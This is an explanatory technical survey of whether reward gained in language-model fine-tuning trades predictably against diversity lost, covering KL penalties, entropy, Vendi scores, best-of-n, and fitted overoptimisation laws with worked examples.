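# Are there predictable tradeoff laws between reward gained and diversity lost during fine-tuning?

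## What is gained, what is lost and how both are measured

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, to a narrower purpose. Much of it aims to raise a reward, which is a score for each output based on either a learned estimate of how much people would like it or a pass/fail check of an answer. A fine-tuned model usually earns more reward than its base model (the model before fine-tuning), but its outputs are usually less varied. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measured this loss across the released training stages of OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. Its diversity score estimates how unpredictable a response still is to a second model given nine other responses to the same prompt, with a discount for implausible text. On 150 general prompts, the average score fell from 0.481 bits per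 byte in the base model to 0.281 after the last stage.

Several research groups have fitted curves relating the reward gained during fine-tuning to the diversity lost, and some call their curves laws. With a reliable law, a developer could predict how much diversity the next gain in reward would remove, and stop in time to avoid diversity collapse, where repeated samples come out nearly the same. Whether any of these curves is reliable enough for that depends a good deal on how reward and diversity are measured.

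### Three ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers by raising the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) in them. It needs no reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* to avoid training a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both probabilities against the base model's.

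In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each a reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scorer is a model of human preferences, its score is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for a trusted "gold" reward such as people's own judgement. When a program checks whether the answer is right, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm for RLVR is GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *SCOPE-RL*).

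A developer can also raise reward without training by using best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. This makes it a natural baseline for the trained methods.

### Distance, uncertainty and coverage

KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's output distribution has moved from the base model's. For a tuned model π, it is the sum, over all outputs y, of π(y) × log[π(y) / base(y)]. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Reinforcement learning often subtracts β times this quantity from the reward, and a large β keeps the model close to the base model. Rafailov and colleagues give preserving diversity as one reason for the penalty.

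Penalizing KL divergence from the base model preserves less diversity than one might hope. This KL weights each output by the tuned model's probability, so an answer that the tuned model has stopped giving contributes nothing. In training runs that *ARMOR* (2026) describes, a heavier penalty shrank this KL drastically, but the KL in the opposite direction, which grows when the tuned model abandons things the base model used to do, stayed disproportionately large. KL can also be large when no diversity has been lost, because it rises when a model replaces one varied set of outputs with a different but equally varied set.

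Token entropy is the average uncertainty of the model's next-token choice. At each position the entropy is −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, which is zero when one token is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Trainers like it because it takes almost no extra computation once they have the probabilities, which they already compute. It can also track variety quite well within a training run. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared it with the variety of word sequences in a 7-billion-parameter maths model and found an average rank correlation of 0.88 across four training settings.

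Uncertainty about the next token doesn't always mean uncertainty about the solution. A model may alternate between "so" and "therefore" and still reach the same answer by the same route every time. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found the largest entropy reductions in tokens unrelated to the task, which suggests that much of a drop in entropy can come from more uniform style. For this reason, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also reports answer-level entropy, computed from how often each final answer appears among 32 samples.

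Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Pass@1 is single-try accuracy, while pass@k at large k measures coverage, the range of problems that a model can solve at all. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c that passed the tests, and computed 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One of their example problems had a single-try success rate of 0.005. At that rate, at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds about 39% of the time, so a model's pass@100 can be much higher than its pass@1.

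Pass@k is a flawed measure of diversity because it rises with accuracy. A model that always gives the same right answer has a perfect pass@k for every k. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) therefore propose measuring the probability that two correct samples are different solutions. They built tasks, such as colouring a graph, where a program can tell which solution an answer represents. On one set of 128 colouring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol made eight attempts at each problem. All 1,024 attempts were correct, but the eight attempts at a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average.

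### Measures of variety in the outputs themselves

The oldest text metric divides the number of distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, by the total number of n-grams. It measures only wording, so random strings would score very high. Khoriaty and colleagues compare metrics on a benchmark by Tevet and Berant, in which each low-variety set contains five paraphrases of one story continuation and each high-variety set contains five different continuations. The distinct n-gram scores, which Tevet and Berant had already computed, had a rank correlation of essentially zero with the true labels.

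Embedding distance handles paraphrase better. A second model turns each output into a vector, and the metric is the average dissimilarity between pairs of vectors. On the same benchmark, one such metric reached correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) points out, though, that average dissimilarity flattens as variety grows. If samples fall evenly into m wholly unlike groups, the average is 1 − 1/m, so when a model goes from 40 kinds of output to 20, the metric only falls from 0.975 to 0.95. A curve fitted to this metric would show almost no loss of diversity until very late.

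Friedman and Dieng's own measure, the Vendi score, avoids the flattening. It starts from a table K of similarities between all n samples, with 1 for identical items. The eigenvalues λ of K/n sum to one, and the score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). One can read it as an effective number of distinct items, since n identical samples score 1 and n wholly dissimilar samples score n. The drop from 40 groups to 20 halves it. However, the user has to supply the similarity function, and someone who compares pictures by colour will get a different score from someone who compares the same pictures by shape. The score also does not measure quality, so it needs a quality measure beside it. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a family of variants, some more sensitive to rare items and others to duplicates.

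### A model with three answers

A small example shows how the measures can differ. Suppose the base model answers a question with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B are right and earn reward 1, while C is wrong and earns 0. Each answer is a single token, so token entropy equals answer entropy.

Training with a KL penalty maximises mean reward minus β times KL, and the best possible policy for this objective has a known form:

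π(y) = base(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this policy maximizes the objective, call it p. The objective for any policy q equals β × [log Z − KL(q ‖ p)], which is largest when q equals p.

With β = 0.5, each right answer gets a weight of exp(2), about 7.39, and the wrong one gets a weight of 1. Multiplying the base probabilities by these weights gives 3.69, 2.22 and 0.20, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03. Mean reward rises from 0.80 to 0.97, entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.78 nats, and the KL from the base model is 0.12.

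This policy has lost nothing of value. The ratio of A to B stays at 5 to 3 because both got the same weight, and the whole fall in entropy comes from C. Measuring only entropy would suggest that about a quarter of the variety was lost. A later analysis of the Olmo 3 models tries to separate removed errors from real narrowing. The table compares this policy with the base model and two others.

| Policy | A, B, C | Mean reward | Entropy | KL | Pass@2 | Chance that two right answers differ |
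|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0 | 0.960 | 0.47 |
| Reweighted, β = 0.5 | 0.60, 0.36, 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.999 | 0.47 |
| Right answers evened out | 0.48, 0.48, 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| Collapsed onto A | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.000 | 0 |

For right/wrong rewards the exchange between reward and KL even has an exact formula. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, writes the base model's accuracy as A₁ and the accuracy after reweighting as μ. The price of reaching μ is then

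KL = μ log(μ / A₁) + (1 − μ) log[(1 − μ) / (1 − A₁)]

With A₁ = 0.8 and μ = 0.967, this gives 0.124 nats, as above. As β shrinks to zero, the policy approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed, and its KL divergence from the base model approaches −log A₁, here 0.22 nats. A tuned model that is at least as accurate as the base model and has a KL divergence above this limit must have changed the balance between A and B.

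d'Aliberti and colleagues compared a 3-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR, with three algorithms on five kinds of task, and found less variety among correct answers after training in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the Python tasks, one algorithm cut the number of test prompts that the model solved in more than one way from 73 to as few as 22. The researchers attribute the loss to feedback in the sampling, where an answer with a small early lead appears more often, gets more reinforcement and so appears more often still, while an answer that no longer appears gets no reinforcement.

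Dymetman puts more weight on the limits of what a model can represent. A network can easily memorize one right answer, but it may be unable to keep every right answer in its original proportion. In a toy test with 27 possible sequences, 9 of them right, Dymetman trained a model whose predictions depended only on the previous token. At β = 0.1, the model put 97% of its probability on one sequence, although the same model family contained far more varied policies.

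*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of diversity to the objective itself. If the base model gives A a probability of 0.79 and B 0.01, and both earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps that 79-to-1 ratio. When β is small, slight differences in reward also produce enormous differences in probability. If A earned 1.0 and B 0.9, β = 0.5 would multiply the ratio between them by 1.2, and β = 0.01 would multiply it by about 22,000. These explanations seem compatible, and more than one may apply in the same run. They matter for curve-fitting because each ties the loss of diversity to a different factor (the sampling, the network or the reward scale).

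### Training paths, sweeps and frontiers

Even after the measures are chosen, "the curve of reward against diversity" can mean three things. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model three times, with a strong, a medium and a weak KL penalty, and tests each run at three checkpoints. In these invented results, each cell contains the reward followed by the Vendi score of ten samples.

| KL penalty | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 (end) |
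|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.50, 9.0 | 0.58, 8.5 | 0.60, 8.2 |
| Medium | 0.55, 8.0 | 0.68, 6.5 | 0.72, 5.0 |
| Weak | 0.62, 7.0 | 0.75, 4.0 | 0.70, 2.0 |

A training path follows one run through its checkpoints, along a row of the table. On the weak-penalty path, reward rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.70, while variety decreases throughout. A sweep connects the endpoints of runs with different settings, which are in the last column (rewards of 0.60, 0.72 and 0.70). The frontier is the highest reward that any checkpoint reaches while keeping at least a given amount of variety. For a minimum Vendi score of 4, that reward is 0.75, from a checkpoint that is not in the sweep, and it is still 0.75 for a minimum score of 2.

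Moving from a score of 5 to a score of 2 lowers reward by 0.02 on the sweep but raises it by 0.03 on the frontier, although both use the same nine measurements. A frontier can never bend downwards because it excludes overshooting checkpoints by definition. It also depends on which runs were done, since an extra run can raise it but not lower it.

Rafailov and colleagues plotted a similar frontier, with KL in place of diversity. They made 22 runs with different methods and penalty settings on a task of writing positive film reviews, and tested each policy every 100 steps. At every KL, DPO reached more reward than PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, even though both optimise the same objective, so the frontier they measured depended partly on the optimiser.

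The frontier also depends on the choice of measure. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the policy with the lowest KL at a given reward and the policy with the highest entropy at that reward have different formulas. For example, the policies in the two middle rows of the three-answer table both earn 0.97, but the first is closer to the base model and the second has more entropy.

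Varying the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are during generation, can also trace the tradeoff without any training. Chen and colleagues found that one of their code models did best at temperature 0.2 for pass@1 and at 0.8 for pass@100. Comparing the diversity of two models therefore means little unless their temperatures are known.

### When a curve is a law

Reward tends to rise during fine-tuning while diversity tends to fall, and almost any formula with two free coefficients will fit two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions. Four tests are stricter than checking for a smooth fit.

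1. The formula is fixed. The same equation, chosen before the new data arrive, has to fit run after run, with only its coefficients free to change. One candidate is R = −a·exp(H) + b, for accuracy R and token entropy H, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) quotes from Cui and colleagues.
2. It accurately predicts data that played no part in the fit, such as the end of a run from its beginning, or a whole run from others. The error has to be small next to the change in reward at stake.
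3. The coefficients carry over to new models and tasks, or somebody can predict them from things known before training. Dymetman's ideal formula passes easily: its one coefficient is the base model's accuracy, which anyone can measure on the first day. The same algebra shows how badly a raw setting can travel. To reach 90% accuracy, β must be 0.23 if the base model is right a tenth of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time.
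4. The relation survives when someone changes diversity on purpose. If entropy and accuracy merely drift together as training goes on, a developer who props up the entropy will find that accuracy no longer follows the curve.

The fourth test is the most demanding, and studies disagree about it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some studies find falling entropy harmful and others find it helpful, and asks whether entropy directly affects performance at all. Wang and colleagues built a method that holds entropy near a chosen level throughout training, and accuracy in their runs was highest at an intermediate level. A formula such as Cui and colleagues' instead predicts that accuracy keeps rising until entropy reaches zero.

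## Reward against distance from the starting model

The oldest of these curves relates reward to KL divergence from the model before tuning, and does not measure diversity directly. As the divergence grows, the outputs first improve and then get worse, even though the score that training maximises is still rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fitted this curve with OpenAI's GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Later groups have extended their equations to other methods and tried to derive them from theory.

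### A model in place of human judges

Overoptimisation begins when the proxy reward keeps rising but the gold reward stalls or falls. Detecting this requires gold scores for a huge number of outputs, which would cost too much to collect from humans. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of humans, to supply the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels to serve as proxies.

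The researchers then had a language model with 1.2 billion parameters answer general instructions, and optimised its answers against one proxy at a time using either best-of-n or PPO. They normalised the gold scores to a variance of 1, with the base model averaging 0, so a gain of 1 means one standard deviation.

Their measure of distance is d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so its root behaves more like an ordinary distance. With R for the gain in gold reward, the fitted formulas are:

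Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Each proxy has its own α and β. Here β is a fitted coefficient, not the strength of a KL penalty, which is written λ below.

Roughly, α describes how much gold reward each unit of distance brings at first, and β describes how quickly that return shrinks. Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients with different faults in the proxy, one of which is noise. If a proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, a gain in the proxy score brings only half as large a gain in the gold score on average. That lowers α, but it can't make the curve turn down, because the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score.

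For the curve to turn down, the proxy must be systematically wrong about outputs unlike those it learned from. For example, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to such errors, and β shrank as the proxies got larger.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look quite different. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers from the model, one small proxy gave "A sponge" the highest score. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was about a tornado and had a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole and had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge answer.

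### Where the curves peak

The best-of-n formula is a parabola in d. Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain peaks at α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β − β log d. The gain therefore peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, a KL of about 20 nats, and the gain is 1.79.

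The exponential makes this second peak hard to locate in advance. If β were 0.35 instead of 0.4, the predicted peak would move from 20 nats to 41. A developer who trained to 41 nats when the true β was 0.4 would still gain 1.65, only slightly below the peak reward, because the curve is flat near its top. But the model would have moved about twice as far in KL as it needed to.

The reinforcement learning formula also can't describe the very start of training, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removes the problem, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

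Gao and colleagues also use the formula to estimate how much fresh labels would help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and retrains the proxy on new comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain is larger by βd log k than with a single stage. In the example above, four stages would add about 2.5 at the distance of the original peak. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

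### How well the first curves predicted

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the earlier fits extrapolated well to the new range. For reinforcement learning, they also fitted the early part of each curve and compared the extrapolation with the rest, but this is weaker evidence because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

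For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for all proxies and only β changed. A developer with several small proxies could therefore estimate the curve for a larger one. The pattern was less regular when the researchers varied the amount of preference data, and below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

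The experiments covered only two sizes of language model, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started from a higher score and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL. The proxy scores were harder to model than the gold scores, and no formula fitted them satisfactorily.

PPO reached its peak gold reward at a much higher KL than best-of-n, and it also took much more KL for the reward to fall afterwards. Without a penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's grew only with log n. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. They conclude that KL is unsuitable for comparing the amount of optimisation across methods.

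Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL in their runs, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### The KL of best-of-n

Best-of-n involves no training, so researchers calculate its KL instead of measuring it. Rank all possible outputs by reward and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An output drawn from the base model is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winning output has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ compared with the base model. The KL is the average logarithm of that density over winning outputs, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, and therefore

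KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

In the example above, the peak at 4 nats corresponds to an n of about 147. Each further nat requires roughly 2.7 times as many samples.

The derivation assumes that rewards never tie and that each output is very unlikely, so samples rarely repeat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-10 returns the bad answer with probability 1/1,024. The formula gives a KL of 1.40 nats, but the true KL is 0.69 and cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.693) for any n.

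They also bound the error by 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. This bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats at n = 1,000 only if δ is under about 5 in 100 million, which is possible for long free-form answers but not for multiple-choice ones. A reward curve plotted with the formula will therefore be stretched to the right if the task has few possible answers.

### Preference tuning without a reward model

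Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. They tuned language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained each combination of model size and method at seven penalty strengths. In place of a gold reward, they used the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

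As KL increased, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. The smallest model's win rate peaked and began to fall almost at once, while that of the largest model trained with IPO hardly declined. In runs with a weak penalty, performance was often best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse.

Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. These results support using the square root of KL as the measure of distance and a curve that bends, but they do not settle which bending curve is right. Fitting measured points is also an easier test than the advance prediction of 2022.

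Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to preference data that don't fully determine the model's probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. The loss is lowest whenever the model treats those two alike, whether it splits the probability equally between them or puts it all on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved a substantial amount of probability to sequences absent from the data.

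### A ceiling on the gain

Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trying shapes until one fitted. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive the rising part from a simple model of selection. In this model, the gold reward of each possible response is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The base policy picks responses without information about their rewards, so it earns μ on average. The tuned policy can use preference data in any way that keeps its KL from the base policy at or below K. Its gain Δ then can't exceed σ√(2K).

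The proof starts from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the tuned policy is at most the KL plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the base policy. Aouad and colleagues set f = t(R − μ), where R is now the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the base policy R is normal, so the logarithm equals t²σ²/2, and

tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2

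Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(K/2) and their sum is σ√(2K).

With σ = 1 and K = 4, the ceiling is 2.83. Selecting by the gold reward itself nearly reaches this ceiling, since the largest of 147 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.64. In the earlier example, best-of-n gains only 1 at the same distance because it selects by an imperfect proxy.

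The reinforcement learning formula must break down at small KL, where it exceeds the ceiling. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and normally distributed rewards with unit variance, this happens at any KL below about 0.13 nats.

The square-root limit depends on how often extreme rewards occur. The 2024 paper *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* showed that reward gain grows no faster than √KL if the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. With heavier tails, the limit can grow in proportion to KL.

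This is a problem if the heavy tail consists of errors in the proxy, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not correct for them. For example, suppose the base model produces some worthless output with probability exp(−100), and the proxy mistakenly gives it a reward of 10,000. Moving 1% of the probability to that output raises the average proxy reward by 100 and adds less than 1 nat of KL divergence.

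A ceiling says what no method can exceed, which is less than a developer would like to know. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the exact gain of the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength λ:

gain = λ × [KL(tuned ‖ base) + KL(base ‖ tuned)]

The second term is the KL in the opposite direction. In the three-answer example of the previous section, with a penalty of 0.5, the two terms are 0.124 and 0.210. Half their sum is 0.167, which matches the rise in mean reward from 0.80 to 0.97. When rewards are normally distributed, the two terms are equal and the gain is exactly σ√(2K), so the ceiling is attainable.

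Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to calculate the frontier of reward against KL from samples of the base model, before any training. In their tests, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were typically enough, although weak KL penalties required more.

They compared this frontier with real methods on two tasks, summarisation and the safe handling of harmful requests. Best-of-n came close to it at every KL, though it needed an n of almost 10,000 at the highest KL. PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it, even though the researchers had searched widely for good settings and reported the best runs. The exact law therefore describes the ideal policy but not the trained models. A developer can use it to calculate in advance the highest reward possible at a given KL, but still has to train the model to find out how far short it falls.

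### How many comparisons the proxy has seen

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If the proxy has learned from M comparisons, the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. At best, a policy can pick the best relevant response among those 2M, and the expected maximum of n normal variables grows only as the square root of log n.

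They also construct a case that comes within a factor of √2 of the bound for large K and M. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which takes at most M comparisons, and choose from the resulting complete ranking. The same growth rate holds when the labels contain random errors.

Under this law, the data ceiling rises slowly as data is added. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. The law also implies that more KL is useless once K exceeds about log(pM), which could help a developer choose a KL limit. Beyond that point the ceiling stays flat rather than falling, because a policy that used its data perfectly would leave the extra KL unused. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore comes from a proxy's mistakes, which this formula does not cover.

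Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the gold scores, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data covered 1,000 prompts from a public chat arena, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. They trained each proxy on ten amounts of this data, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to pick the best of n responses to 128 new prompts, which had 8,192 stored responses each, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any n.

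For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, they fitted four formulas with two free coefficients each. The R² (the share of the variation that a formula accounts for) was 0.992 for the formula in √log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M.

These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't distinguish √log M from log M for the smallest proxy. A paired test of the two gave an adjusted p-value of 1.000, and when a third of the labels were wrong, log M fitted slightly better. This is probably because the two curves are almost the same over this range. After rescaling to match at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. They would diverge with 100 times more data, where √log M predicts a further gain equal to 59% of the rise already seen and log M predicts 74%. The evidence is better for the two larger proxies with error-free labels,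 where the tests favour √log M under both optimisation methods.

This evidence has several limits. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. Their second method imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it only reweights the stored responses, and trained models can fall well short of that ideal. The larger datasets also contain more prompts, and the smallest covers just two, so the experiment does not show what more comparisons on the same prompts would do. The gold scores for the four prompts they examined were not normally distributed but leaned towards low values. The curve still fitted, which suggests either that the law doesn't depend closely on its assumptions or that a slowly rising curve is easy to fit.

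### From distance to diversity

Reading any of these curves as a tradeoff between reward and diversity assumes that a model's outputs become less varied as it moves further from its base model. But a model can move far from its base without losing diversity, or lose diversity while staying close to it.

Suppose a base model answers in English 99.9% of the time and in French 0.1% of the time, with each language spread evenly over its own 1,000 answers. Fine-tuning swaps the two percentages. The KL is about 6.9 nats, well past the best-of-n peak in the earlier example, but the entropy is unchanged, and so is the expected number of different answers in any number of samples.

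In practice, fine-tuning can even increase diversity. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four language models on people's answers to social surveys and measured the probability that two responses to the same prompt match. Before training, the median for three of the models was 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With enough training data, all four came close to the human level, so those three became more varied as they moved away from their starting point. This was supervised training with no reward to raise, so the results can't show how much diversity is lost as reward increases, but they show that distance alone does not necessarily reduce diversity. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), a set of models tuned as separate agents also moved away from the base model but scored higher on diversity than a single tuned model.

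In the opposite case, the KL is small but the variety disappears. For example, a base model might give one answer 90% of the time and split the other 10% equally among 100 alternatives. If the tuned model always gives the main answer, the KL is −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats. A hundred samples from the base model contain between 10 and 11 different answers on average, while a hundred from the tuned model contain one. Beirami and colleagues' two-answer model also loses nearly all its entropy while the KL stays below 0.7 nats. Pan and colleagues observe that the usual objective permits this, because a policy can stay close to the base model in KL while concentrating on a few high-reward answers.

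There is a mathematical link between the two quantities, but it is loose. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the probability of two responses coinciding can't change by more than √KL. Since no probability can change by more than 1, the bound rules nothing out at 1 nat or more, which includes the example peaks above, at 4 and 20 nats. Even at a KL of 0.01 nats, the bound would allow a base model with the equivalent of 1,000 equally likely answers to fall to about 10.

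In practice, penalising KL often protects diversity. *SuperHF* (2023) compares two training runs that differ only in the penalty. Without one, the model reached the highest reward but its outputs became very similar. With a penalty of 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower and the outputs stayed about as varied as the base model's. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity kept falling throughout training without a penalty, and that a penalty preserved some of it but lowered training accuracy, provided the base model was reasonably capable.

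However, the strength of the penalty doesn't by itself determine how much diversity is lost. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares a standard method with a curiosity-driven one at two penalty strengths. The curiosity-driven method produced more varied outputs at both, without losing reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that under common settings both directions of the KL penalty favour a concentrated policy, so reversing the direction doesn't solve the problem.

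The tradeoff can also differ greatly between tasks. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters under six penalty strengths and compared it with their own method, which rehearses correct solutions from earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty kept the variety among correct answers at 0.93, close to the initial 0.91, and pass@8 was 0.83. Rehearsal did worse on both, with 0.56 and 0.80. On the MathIR task, the same penalty left variety at only 0.10, compared with 0.04 for rehearsal, and pass@8 was 0.21, compared with 0.82 for rehearsal. They attribute the difference partly to the starting model, because staying close to it can keep diversity high only where its answers were already varied.

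## Accuracy against token entropy in maths and code

When a program checks the answers, training has no learned proxy whose mistakes it can exploit, and accuracy tends to level off rather than turn down. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, connect this levelling off with a loss of token entropy. They report that accuracy rises as entropy falls, along the curve

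R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average token entropy in nats, and a and b are positive coefficients fitted to each run. Cui and colleagues describe the model as trading entropy for reward, which is the best-known claim of a direct exchange between the two.

The formula resembles Gao and colleagues' curves, with entropy in place of KL divergence, but it does not follow from them. The KL from the base model equals the average of −log base(y) over the tuned model's outputs, minus the tuned model's entropy. If the base model gave every output the same probability, that average would be constant, and each one-nat increase in KL would lower entropy by exactly one nat. With a real base model, the average changes too, so the relation between reward and entropy has to be tested separately.

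### Eleven models and 2,400 steps

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were maths problems with checkable answers and programming problems with tests. In each round, a model generated eight answers to each of 512 prompts. They discarded prompts whose eight answers were all right or all wrong, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer to a prompt earns the same reward. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so nothing in the objective kept entropy from falling.

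The formula relates H, averaged over batches of training prompts, to R, which is accuracy on separate test problems such as the maths benchmarks MATH500 and AIME 2024. The Qwen models and the largest Mistral model were trained on a harder set of maths problems, and the others on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A difference in coefficients between two model families may therefore come from the data as well as from the models.

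Most of the entropy loss and accuracy gain happened very early in training. On average over the 11 models, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain. By step 800, a third of the way through training, these shares had reached 94% and 93%.

### The ceiling in the formula

The quantity exp(H) is roughly the effective number of options a model has for its next token. It equals 1 when one token is certain and 2 when two tokens are equally likely. The formula is linear in this number, so accuracy falls by the coefficient *a* for each extra effective option.

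Accuracy can't rise above b − a, because exp(H) can't fall below 1. The coefficient b alone isn't the ceiling, since a model would need zero options to reach it. The slope of the curve is −a·exp(H), so the same drop in entropy adds less accuracy when entropy is already low. With a = 0.25, lowering entropy by 0.01 nats adds about 0.7 percentage points of accuracy at H = 1 but only 0.25 points near H = 0.

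Cui and colleagues conclude that extra computing power improves accuracy little once entropy is near zero. They attribute the ceiling on accuracy to the model's loss of entropy rather than to an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning, and they think a method that preserved entropy might raise it.

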